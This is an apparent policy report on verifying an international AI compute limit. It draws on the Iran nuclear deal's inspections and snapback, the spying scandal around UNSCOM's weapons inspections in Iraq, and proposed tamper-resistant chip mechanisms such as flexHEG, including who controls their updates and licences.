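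Both sides had well over a year's experience of closer inspection before they committed to the final deal. An interim agreement took effect in January 2014, and by 2015 the IAEA had daily access to the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants and regular access to centrifuge workshops, according to the panel of experts.

The two systems supported each other. If Iran secretly imported material for rotors, it would still need a hidden workshop to make them and a hidden plant to run them. A chip registry that compared memory deliveries with finished chips would work in the same way, since anyone cheating would have to falsify several records and keep them consistent.

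Iran had less power over inspections than over imports. It could block an application in the working group, but if it refused the IAEA access to a suspicious site, five of the eight parties could decide what it had to do. Iran, China and Russia together could not block that decision.

The deal also lost the panel of experts in the conversion. The UN Security Council (2016) took over decisions on sales, with support from the Facilitator and UN staff. In October 2022 Ukraine asked UN experts to inspect drones that it said Iran had sent to Russia in breach of the resolution. Russia and Iran replied that the resolution did not allow UN staff to investigate. The drones were unrelated to enrichment, but the dispute shows why an agreement should specify in advance who investigates alleged violations.

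### What Iran received and what it still risked

Iran accepted all this mainly to end the sanctions. According to the panel, Iran had already received $10.43 billion in 21 instalments under the interim agreement by April 2015. The Council then promised to end its earlier sanctions resolutions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken agreed steps, such as removing about two-thirds of its centrifuges. The IAEA confirmed this in January 2016.

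Iran also kept its enrichment programme, within limits, and gained a legal way to buy nuclear equipment. The resolution provided for some foreign help, including with modernising Iran's reactor at Arak. The Council was due to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption.

The deal kept the sanctions available as a threat through a procedure called snapback. Any country in the deal could notify the Security Council that another was significantly failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

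Normally a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions. Under snapback, the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto the resolution that would keep sanctions lifted, and Russia and China could not protect Iran. This addressed the Western governments' concern that punishing a violation years later would depend on Russian and Chinese votes.

Iran had no comparable way to penalise the United States. Its remedy was to stop complying, and Resolution 2231 recorded Iran's warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to do so.

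### How monitoring collapsed

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, and American officials stopped attending the working group the next day. The IAEA had been reporting that Iran was within the limits, but Trump objected to the terms themselves, including their expiry dates and the lack of restrictions on Iran's missiles, and he restored American sanctions.

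Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them in stages. In December 2019 it complained to the Council that the United States was also ending the exemptions that let foreign companies help convert the Fordow plant. The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but almost every other Council member held that it had given up the right to do so by leaving the deal.

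On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments and its Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The cameras kept running for a time, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 it removed the equipment the IAEA had installed for the deal. Inspectors could still visit declared enrichment plants under Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement, but they could no longer monitor centrifuge production.

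This loss was hard to reverse. A report to the UN Security Council (2023) cites the IAEA's warning that even if Iran resumed full compliance, inspectors could not restore their continuous record of what it had made and would have to establish a new starting count. Iran also barred several experienced inspectors that year and refused four proposed replacements in early 2025.

A chip registry would face the same danger. If inspectors stopped monitoring Huawei's suppliers for six months while the company produced chips at its late-2025 rate, the unrecorded chips could complete about nine simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Resuming the inspections would not show where those chips had gone.

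Meanwhile, Iran's enrichment grew. In December 2024 Iran began feeding uranium already enriched to as much as 20% into some of the centrifuges at Fordow. The IAEA expected this to raise the plant's output of 60%-enriched uranium to more than 34 kg a month, according to the United Nations. By 17 May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium at that level. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, about 42 kg is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for nine. Its total stock of enriched uranium was 9,247.6 kg, about 45 times the deal's limit.

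Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the last inspectors left in early July. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attacks. The suspicion had a precedent, since intelligence services had misused weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s.

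France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, so nobody needed to veto it. The sanctions returned on 28 September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid. By then a few inspectors had returned to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power station. In November the IAEA still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants and could not verify what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60%.

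### Did the monitoring fail?

Monitoring of Iran's declared programme worked as the parties had designed it to. Inspectors confirmed the cuts Iran made in 2015 and 2016, and from 2019 they reported each major breach, so governments had warning that the deal was failing. In December 2024 inspectors were still checking new centrifuges at Fordow within days of Iran starting them.

Critics of the deal raised a stronger objection about undeclared sites, where a dispute over access could last 24 days, long enough for Iran to remove some equipment. The delay was more useful for hiding work on other bomb parts than for hiding enrichment, because uranium leaves particles that are difficult to clean up completely. This gap was real, but it does not explain the deal's collapse, since the United States left for other reasons and Iran then removed working cameras.

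Politics was therefore the main cause, but the deal's design made a political break more damaging. The monitoring of centrifuge workshops depended on the same bargain as sanctions relief, so Iran ended the monitoring after Washington withdrew the relief. Snapback had a similar flaw. The threat of it could deter a government that wanted the deal to survive, but using it would end the deal and probably most of the extra inspections. Its use in September 2025 brought back sanctions but did not help anyone monitor Iran's uranium.

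The parties to a compute limit could reduce this danger by agreeing on smaller penalties for smaller violations. They could also promise to keep the chip registry running for a year or two after either side withdrew from the limit. A government intent on breaking out might ignore that promise, but one that wanted to return to the agreement later would have a reason to keep it.

### Limits of the comparison

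Only Iran was subject to the checks. The other parties promised to lift sanctions, but none opened its nuclear sites to Iranian inspectors. Iran got a say in how the procurement channel worked and a vote in the Joint Commission, but China would probably demand more reciprocity than that.

Iran was also much weaker than the countries it was negotiating with. Its economy had been in recession until late 2014, and inflation had once reached about 40%. Sanctions relief was valuable enough to Iran to justify unusually intrusive monitoring. China has a much larger economy and its own chip industry, and it has already turned down American chips it could have bought. Threatening to restore export controls would therefore give the United States less leverage over China than snapback gave Europe over Iran. A reciprocal agreement would also need a threat that worked against the United States, perhaps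 a Chinese right to restrict rare earth exports again.

The IAEA already had trained inspectors, laboratories and decades of experience in Iran when the negotiations began. Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the deal extended an existing duty. By contrast, no agency inspects AI chips, and neither China nor the United States has accepted any limit on them. A completed training run also leaves no physical trace comparable to the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors look for.

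The parties were wary of setting a precedent, and Resolution 2231 states that the deal's provisions should not be treated as one for any other country.

The procurement channel is a closer model for chips in third countries. Through it, American and Chinese officials in the same working group reviewed sales to a third country, Iran. They could review large orders of AI chips for Malaysia or the Gulf states in the same way, though the buying country would need a seat in the group, as Iran had.

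## How espionage damaged weapons inspection in Iraq

In the 1990s, American intelligence used a United Nations inspection system in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iranian officials who suspected nuclear inspectors of spying could point to this example. Of the arms control cases, it gives a suspicious state the best reason to refuse access.

Iraq had not negotiated the terms of its weapons inspections. An American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991, and in April the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq remained under economic sanctions and had no right to inspect anyone else.

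### Why UNSCOM depended on a few governments

Most people involved expected UNSCOM to finish in about a year, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by the commission that replaced it. UNSCOM therefore started without an approved budget or permanent posts, and governments filled the gaps:

- *Staff.* Governments lent UNSCOM almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors, and paid them. Few people had experience of making chemical or biological weapons, and they came from a handful of countries.
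- *Equipment.* The United States provided a U-2 spy plane, repainted in UN colours. Other governments gave vehicles and helicopters.
- *Intelligence.* UNSCOM relied almost entirely on governments for satellite photographs and often for their interpretation. Inspectors' success had "always depended on intelligence", such as tips from defectors, as The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) put it.

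From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8% of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, which made it less dependent on donations, but by then it was already monitoring Iraqi factories with donated equipment. At missile sites alone it had 74 cameras, some of which could send pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. Governments supplied and maintained the cameras for free, according to an UNSCOM report attached to Türk and van Walsum's (1999) *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*.

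### What Iraq concealed

According to UNSCOM's report, senior Iraqi officials decided in 1991 to declare only some of their weapons. That June, IAEA inspectors photographed nuclear equipment that Iraq had withheld. Iraq then secretly destroyed much of what it was hiding, and later said it had kept no records because it had not expected to have to prove anything. Iraqi personnel also melted down components and scattered unrelated parts where warheads had supposedly been destroyed, to mislead anyone counting the remains.

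The deception worked for four years, until President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq soon admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, and handed over 150 crates of documents at a chicken farm. UNSCOM was hardly a neutral judge of Iraq's conduct, but Iraq's own admissions support much of its account.

After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate who was hiding the weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Aerial photographs showed vehicles leaving Special Republican Guard sites as inspectors approached, and another agency, the Special Security Organization, seemed to be in charge of the concealment. These forces also protected Saddam. Inspectors' demands to enter their buildings in 1996 led to armed standoffs, and in June UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate"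 security concerns in return for access, according to The Washington Institute.

### The radio intercepts

Inspectors could learn how Iraq was hiding weapons by listening to the security forces' radios. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, describe how the operation developed:

1. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders.
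2. Ekeus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment into Iraq, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding.
3. In March 1998 the United States took control and installed automatic monitors, which sent intercepted messages by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency.
4. American officials passed material they considered relevant to Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. They kept the rest.

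The recordings included warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming and orders to hide banned material. Decoding them took too long for inspectors to act the same day, but the recordings helped UNSCOM understand Iraq's methods.

*The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* revealed the operation on 6 January 1999. American officials then confirmed the intercepts and defended them. They said that UNSCOM had asked for help, and that Iraq was to blame because it used the same forces and encrypted frequencies both to hide weapons and to protect its leader. They described anything else the United States had learned as a bonus that had been of little value against Saddam's government. Ekeus said he had told Security Council members about the overlap in early 1997.

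This defence is fairly strong for the first two years, when UNSCOM ran the operation and had a clear need for the recordings. It is much weaker after March 1998, because UNSCOM could no longer tell what Washington was holding back. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only partial ones. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans invited them to NSA headquarters to look at the raw material.

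The United States also had a use for the rest of the intercepted material, because the CIA was working with Saddam's opponents to organise a coup. One attempt failed in June 1996, according to Vest and Madsen (1999). The eavesdropping had begun that February, according to the *Boston Globe* story republished by Global Policy Forum. The timing does not show that the plotters received anything from the intercepts, but an Iraqi security officer would have had good reason to treat the inspections and the plot as connected.

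### The hidden antennas

On 2 March 1999, *The Washington Post* published a more damaging report about equipment that American technicians had installed in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. Citing American officials, the newspaper wrote that the technicians had concealed antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the antennas differed from the radio operation because UNSCOM reportedly did not know about them and because their purpose was to collect military intelligence unrelated to banned weapons. If the report was right, the United States had deceived the inspectors as well as Iraq.

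The White House did not confirm it. Its spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM uncover what Iraq was concealing, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

### What remains disputed

Participants still disagree about who knew what. Butler responded to the January stories by saying, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999). Butler, Ekeus and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about the hidden antennas. The *Post* reported in January that Annan had "convincing evidence" of inspectors helping American eavesdroppers (quoted in Duodu, *Don't lose heart, Kofi Annan*, 1999). Annan's spokesman rejected this account of Annan's beliefs the same day (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*,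 1999).

The reason for the American takeover in March 1998 is also disputed. Ritter accused Washington of pushing out Britain and Israel to gain sole control of the intelligence. American officials said Ekeus and Butler had feared for inspectors' lives if Iraq caught them carrying scanners. Both accounts could be true. Ritter also had a grievance against the Americans, who had cut off his access to the intercepts, partly over an investigation into whether he had given Israel classified information.

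The most serious allegation is that the intercepts helped American planners choose targets in December 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* attributes this allegation to newspaper reports based on sources in Annan's office. The strikes hit the security forces that UNSCOM had been investigating. But the United States had other ways to locate barracks and headquarters, so the choice of targets does not show where the information came from.

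### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. It backed down in November under threat of attack, but in December Butler reported that it was still obstructing his teams. He withdrew his staff on 16 December, shortly before four days of American and British airstrikes began. Iraq then said it would not discuss the inspectors' return until sanctions ended.

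The newspaper disclosures came after Iraq's refusals in 1998, so they cannot explain them. Suspicion of spying may have contributed, because Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for hostile purposes, and had banned American inspectors for a time. But Iraq had been hiding weapons since 1991, long before the first known intercept. It already had other reasons to obstruct inspections, and the spying gave it a respectable argument for doing so.

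The disclosures mattered more to other governments. France, Russia and China already wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. On 17 December 1999 the Council voted 11 to none, with China and three other members abstaining, to replace UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002, so it went almost four years without UN weapons inspections.

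### UNMOVIC's rules

A review panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador had already recommended most of the reforms. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established*, called for a "clear United Nations identity" and said that nobody should use monitoring for purposes outside the Council's resolutions. UNMOVIC's organisational plan, in United Nations (2000), turned this into working rules:

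| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly UN employees, forbidden to take instructions from any government |
| Intelligence | Exchanged with some governments | Received through one office or the chairman, with none sent back |
| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly its own |
| Satellite images | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |

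Under the one-way rule on intelligence, UNMOVIC could still ask a government what its information meant, or say what kind would be useful. But intelligence agencies like to know whether their tips were right, and may share less if they hear nothing back. UNMOVIC admits that it could not judge how much governments withheld. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* describes allegations in 2002 and 2003 that inspectors were not getting all the intelligence they could have used.

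The system was workable, though its trial was short. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months before withdrawing ahead of the American-led invasion in March 2003. It is hard to tell from those months whether the reforms had won Iraq's trust, since Iraq let the inspectors in while American forces were gathering nearby.

The one-way rule would not have prevented the hidden antennas either, because it controlled what UNMOVIC gave to governments. A government that hides a receiver in donated equipment can collect information without the inspectors giving it anything. Buying and examining its own equipment protected UNMOVIC better, but it continued to accept free flights by American U-2s and French Mirages.

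### What the inspections achieved

Despite the spying, UNSCOM did most of its job. Amorim's panel found that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. It had supervised or confirmed the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled, and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. It had also destroyed Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The panel concluded that the bulk of the banned programmes was gone. After the invasion, American searchers found scattered old munitions but no stockpiles.

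UNMOVIC also credits monitoring with deterring new weapons work. Iraq abandoned some secret missile projects once the monitoring system was running, and resumed banned missile activity only while the inspectors were away. UNSCOM would also have found less without intelligence. This is a good argument for inspection and for giving inspectors intelligence, but it does not justify the hidden antennas, which did nothing for disarmament, according to the *Post*. Much of the destruction of chemical weapons was already complete when the eavesdropping began in 1996.

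### Why verification can help an attacker

To prove that Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM had to learn which units moved them, who gave the orders and how the two communicated. Anyone planning a coup or an airstrike would want the same information. More effective inspections were therefore more dangerous to Saddam, even when inspectors stayed within their mandate.

Inspectors of AI data centres would pose a similar danger to their hosts. While counting chips, they would probably see the site's power equipment, and damage to a few transformers could stop every chip in the building. A landmark server on the site, like UNSCOM's camera relay, could do its official job while an extra receiver inside it collected other information.

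One discovery of this kind can ruin later requests for access. A host may accept equipment that works as described until it learns that such equipment can also contain a hidden function. It then has reason to doubt every other device from the same supplier. The spying government gets the intelligence, while future inspectors face much of the resulting distrust. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the allegations would make later arms control agreements harder to verify.

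UNMOVIC's staffing and purchasing rules would be a sensible minimum for an agreement between the United States and China, and technical limits on what inspectors can learn would add protection. Reciprocal inspections would also help, because American officials tempted to hide a receiver in a Chinese data centre would have to consider that Chinese inspectors in Virginia could retaliate, as Iraq could not. But China could also decline to take part. UNMOVIC doubts that later inspections will be modelled on the power to go anywhere at any time, which the Security Council imposed on a defeated country.

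Iraq secretly destroyed much of the weaponry it was hiding, but without witnesses or records it could not prove this, and inspectors reasonably kept searching. A company that scrapped 5,000 old chips without telling anyone could put its government in the same position. The parties would need to have inspectors watch the chips being crushed, or agree in advance what other evidence would be enough to remove them from the chip registry.

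## Redesigning chip mechanisms so that rivals can trust them

American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment. A government worried about such tampering would want a say in how verification devices are designed and made. This matters even more for AI chips, because a device inside a chip might be able to stop the chip as well as report on it. Researchers have proposed chip mechanisms that rival states could inspect or even build together. Most of these ideas grew out of American plans for enforcing export controls.

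### Origins in export control

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to AI hardware that reports on or restricts how that hardware is used. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), BIS asked companies in October 2023 for hardware that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models", and suggested exempting chips with such hardware from some controls.

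CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where regulators required one, an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. The report proposed using these modules for export enforcement first and for international agreements later.

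The same year, RAND, an American research organisation, described two restrictions in more detail, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under "offline licensing", a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. Under a "fixed set", a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips, so its owner could not link enough chips for a large training run. Both restrictions would give an outsider power over the chip's owner without giving the owner any assurance about anyone else.

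Some treaty proposals contain similar restrictions. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, four include kill switches, and two include both. China would therefore have to watch for kill switches in a draft treaty too.

### The argument for export control first

Secure hardware takes years to develop, and there is no AI treaty to fund the work. People who favour reuse argue that export control can fund it now. Governments want to verify where exported chips are, and AI companies want to stop thieves from copying their models. If chipmakers build secure hardware to meet this demand, the US and China could adopt it later for an agreement. IAPS made the same case in September 2026, describing export control as "an opportunity to test the mechanisms" that future agreements might need. Even if no agreement followed, the work would have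 improved export-control enforcement.

CNAS suggested relaxing export controls for companies that adopted the mechanisms. This would also finance the work without much public money, because the companies would pay for the research out of the sales they expected to gain. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that researchers cannot wait until governments need the technology, because new features take so long to reach commercial chips.

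The most detailed account of the transition comes from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They propose a device called a flexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor beside an AI chip that proves or enforces agreed rules. It could develop in four steps:

1. Chipmakers improve confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip works on it and lets the chip attest to its software.
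2. Governments require these features in sensitive data centres, such as foreign ones that handle export-controlled models.
3. After a serious AI incident, for example, the major powers extend the system to leading AI laboratories as a stopgap.
4. An international body examines the design, takes sample components apart, and oversees the development of a replacement that all sides approve.

Some of the demand that this plan relied on has disappeared. Petrie and colleagues expected the AI diffusion rule to create a market for secure hardware, but BIS has since rescinded the rule. The Chip Security Act might create some demand instead. But Nvidia could probably comply with location software, so the Act would give the company little reason to develop an enclosure that could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

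The order of the steps also creates a political problem. Foreign data centres would have to use the mechanism before American laboratories did, so China would have years to get used to seeing it as a tool for controlling foreigners.

### Why commercial security may be too weak

Export control and mutual verification need different kinds of assurance. *Trusted Chips*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that export controls keep chips away from adversaries, whereas calls for "trusted" chips aim to assure buyers that their chips are safe. A shared mechanism would have to do both. CSIS also suggests that an export agency might be satisfied with 95% compliance. But if 5% of the world's AI chips escaped a compute limit, they could complete about 35 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

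Chipmakers also design their products to resist attackers weaker than a government. Nvidia built the H100's security features mainly so that cloud customers could share hardware safely. Ansari reports that RAND found these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Under a treaty, a government could take a chip to its own laboratory and spend months trying to defeat its security.

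In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give commercial reasons for weak chip security. Chip companies hurry to release products before their competitors, and most buyers cannot judge how secure a chip is. A company may also build its security functions so closely into its own processors that other manufacturers cannot copy them separately. This would be a problem if an agreement had to cover both Nvidia and Huawei.

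Ansari sorts attackers by what they can do. A company trying to avoid a rule will mostly look for software flaws. A better-equipped group might extract a chip's secret key by measuring tiny changes in its power use. A state can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari considers backdoors a more serious threat from states, because one inserted during design or manufacture would affect every chip in a production run. A treaty mechanism has to withstand attacks by both the government that owns the chip and the government of the country where it was made.

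Reviewers may not be able to tell whether an odd feature is a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Some unexplained parts of DES turned out to protect it against an attack that outside researchers published only around 1990. Chinese engineers who found an unexplained circuit in an Nvidia security module could face the same uncertainty, even if the circuit was there for a good reason.

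### How a flexHEG works

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist, came up with the original flexHEG concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a three-part study of it. Beijing will not see a project sponsored by a British government agency as neutral, but the designers want to publish everything so that other countries can check it themselves.

The first main component is the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It can monitor the instructions and data that enter and leave the chip, so it can keep a record of what the chip does. It can also encrypt data and sign statements. The second is the secure enclosure, a tamper-resistant casing around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the device's secret keys,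 so the device can no longer sign a believable statement.

Suppose China is the Prover and has trained a model on 29,000 chips with flexHEGs. The devices could show that the run stayed below a limit of 10^26 FLOP in four steps:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performed for the run.
2. It signs the count, encrypts it and sends it to the other guarantee processors.
3. The processors add up the counts, after checking that none is missing or included twice.
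4. They issue a signed statement that the total was below 10^26 FLOP.

The American Verifier would check the signature without learning the exact total, the training data or the method. According to Petrie and colleagues, the devices could also prove that a given set of chips had never trained a model above the limit. That would distinguish one large run from ten small ones, which neither a location check nor a cloud bill can reliably do. The proof would not cover chips outside the set, so the parties would still need a registry and a search for hidden capacity.

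In theory, software could prove some of the same things without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, shows mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. But such methods are still "egregiously expensive" for AI, according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank.

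### Proving compliance or enforcing rules

A flexHEG that only proves compliance lets its owner run anything. The owner decides whether to issue a statement and knows what it contains. A refusal may make other governments suspicious, but the device does nothing about it. Engineers could instead configure the device to enforce rules, which gives outsiders more power:

| Configuration | What happens if a run would exceed the limit | Who could stop the chip through the device |
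|---|---|---|
| Proof only | The owner cannot get a statement of compliance | Nobody |
| Fixed rules | The device blocks the run | Those who can change the rules |
| Operating licence | The device may block the run if the licence does not cover it | Those who issue licences |

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on proof would probably be more stable than one based on enforcement, even though enforcement prevents a government from abandoning the limit overnight. With proof, if one side left, the other could respond immediately. With enforcement, a state that had secretly found a way round the device could train whatever it liked while its rival's chips were still restricted. They would prefer enforcement if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, but in 2025 they did not find that plausible.

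Hardware that only proves compliance is also the better choice for the US and China because it needs no function that can stop a chip. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) similarly wants the hardware to preserve its owner's trust and contain no covert channel for surveillance. As with any AI chip, updates are the difficulty. Unless both sides control them, an update could make a device that only proves compliance start enforcing rules.

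### Three routes to joint trust

Aarne and Petrie describe three methods for rival states to get a device they all trust, and recommend using different methods for different components.

Each side's experts would review an existing design by examining its plans and source code and asking the designers to justify their choices. This suits the firmware and the logical design of the guarantee processor, because engineers can test a finished program thoroughly and sometimes prove mathematically that it does what it should. The experts could start from open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. A review does not show what the factory made, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the ARIA study, suggests comparing the plans with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

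*Designing a new component together.* Joint design suits the enclosure because physical security is a less settled science than cryptography, and nobody can prove that a casing will resist every tool. If American and Chinese engineers had to explain each material and sensor to one another as they worked, either side would find it harder to hide a deliberate weakness. The main drawback is that joint design takes a long time.

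The US and China could duplicate the guarantee processor, each building one to the same specification, and put both in every device. Everything would pass through the two processors, and their outputs would have to match. An American backdoor could not produce a false statement alone, because the Chinese processor's output would differ. This works best with two blocs. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, duplication raises the cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps one casing inside another.

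Duplication protects better against false statements than against sabotage. American engineers could hide a fault that made their processor give wrong answers after a certain date. The processors' outputs would then stop matching, and if a mismatch locked the device, Chinese data centres would shut down. A proof-only device could avoid this by withholding its statements after a mismatch while letting the AI chip keep working. China would then have to explain a verification failure, which is much less damaging than losing its computing power.

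Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build a component for the other's chips. This could work for the enclosure, because each bloc would want the other's to be as hard to open as possible. But it would be a mistake to do this with the guarantee processor, which handles all the chip's data and may decide whether the chip can run. If the US alone built the processors for Chinese chips, a deliberate flaw in the licence function could let Washington restrict them, as China feared in the H20 dispute.

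An enclosure built by a rival could also contain a kill switch, because Petrie and colleagues include an option to blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip after tampering. They would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Rival states would do better to leave out the fuses. Erasing the signing key is enough to reveal that something has happened to the device, and without fuses an accidental trigger would not destroy an expensive chip.

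### Checking what the factory makes

A factory could add a backdoor to a good design, so Aarne and Petrie propose supervising production. Staff from each major bloc would be present at the factory, and its machines could make a different design only with an international representative's authorisation. A party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. The overseers would randomly assign processors to testing sites and finished devices to customers, so that nobody could steer a compromised batch to a friendly tester or a chosen buyer. They would also publish the whole process and pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it.

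Testers would then choose a small random sample of finished devices for much more demanding tests. They would feed the devices unusual inputs, check that tampering triggered the erasure of keys, and take detailed images of at least some of the circuits. If they test each device with probability p, and n devices are compromised, the chance that they test at least one compromised device is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

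Aarne and Petrie use a rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives these results:

| Compromised devices | Chance that testers pick at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Their own figure of 63% for 1,000 devices is correct, but the footnote explaining it mislabels the formula as the chance that testers pick none. That chance is (1 − p)^n, or about 37%.

Testing a modest sample of devices is enough to deter large-scale cheating. If a state compromised the 29,000 devices it needed for a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, testers would almost certainly pick some of them. Sampling protects much less against theft because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model.

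Sampling a compromised device also helps only if the tests reveal the problem. If they find a hidden flaw only half the time, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63% to 39%. Sampling can catch a dishonest factory, but the design review is still necessary because if the flaw is in the approved design, every scan will match the plans.

Owners could still tamper with devices after delivery. The registry would let inspectors choose installed devices at random and examine their enclosures. The devices could also log when they were switched off, so an owner who took some to a laboratory would have to explain the gap. Failed devices would go to a trusted site for destruction, which would help prevent disputes like the one over the weapons Iraq destroyed in secret.

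### Who controls updates

Every flexHEG would need updates to fix security flaws. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie propose, the device would accept an update only if every "approver" had signed it. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and the assemblers would store each approver's public key in the device. If the US and China were both approvers, the US could not add a kill switch without China's signature.

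Each firmware update would expire after a set period, such as three months, and a device with expired firmware would lock, so owners would have to install new versions. This creates another kind of kill switch, because a government could refuse to sign the next update and wait for the current one to expire. The danger would be greatest if a state could bypass the device on its own chips, since it could then block updates and shut down everyone else's.

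Aarne and Petrie address this by letting a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current version. They suggest a majority as one possibility, but this would not help with only two approvers, because a majority of two is both of them. The US and China would have to choose between two risks:

- *If both must sign an extension*, either can shut down the other's data centres by refusing.
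- *If one signature is enough*, neither can do that. But after they agree on stricter rules, either could secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips.

The second risk is easier to tolerate. Chips could attest to the version they were running and block any return to an older version after installing a new one. A government might still report some chips as missing and keep running them under the old rules, so inspectors would need the registry here too. Adding a third approver would allow decisions by majority, but any two approvers could then combine against the other.

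The simplest solution for a proof-only device is to let it keep computing after it expires but stop it from signing statements. Owners would have a reason to update, and no government could use the expiry date to cause a shutdown. An enforcing device could fall back on a basic set of rules that always allowed small clusters and approved models, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.

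Operating licences raise the same question about signatures. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, with each block checking separately for authorisation. It also mentions systems in which several parties must agree before anyone can use a chip. If every party had to agree, any one of them could disable the chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie instead suggest that a licence from any one of several major states would be enough. China could then always license its own chips, and they would stop only if every licensing state, including China, refused.

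### What exists and what remains unproven

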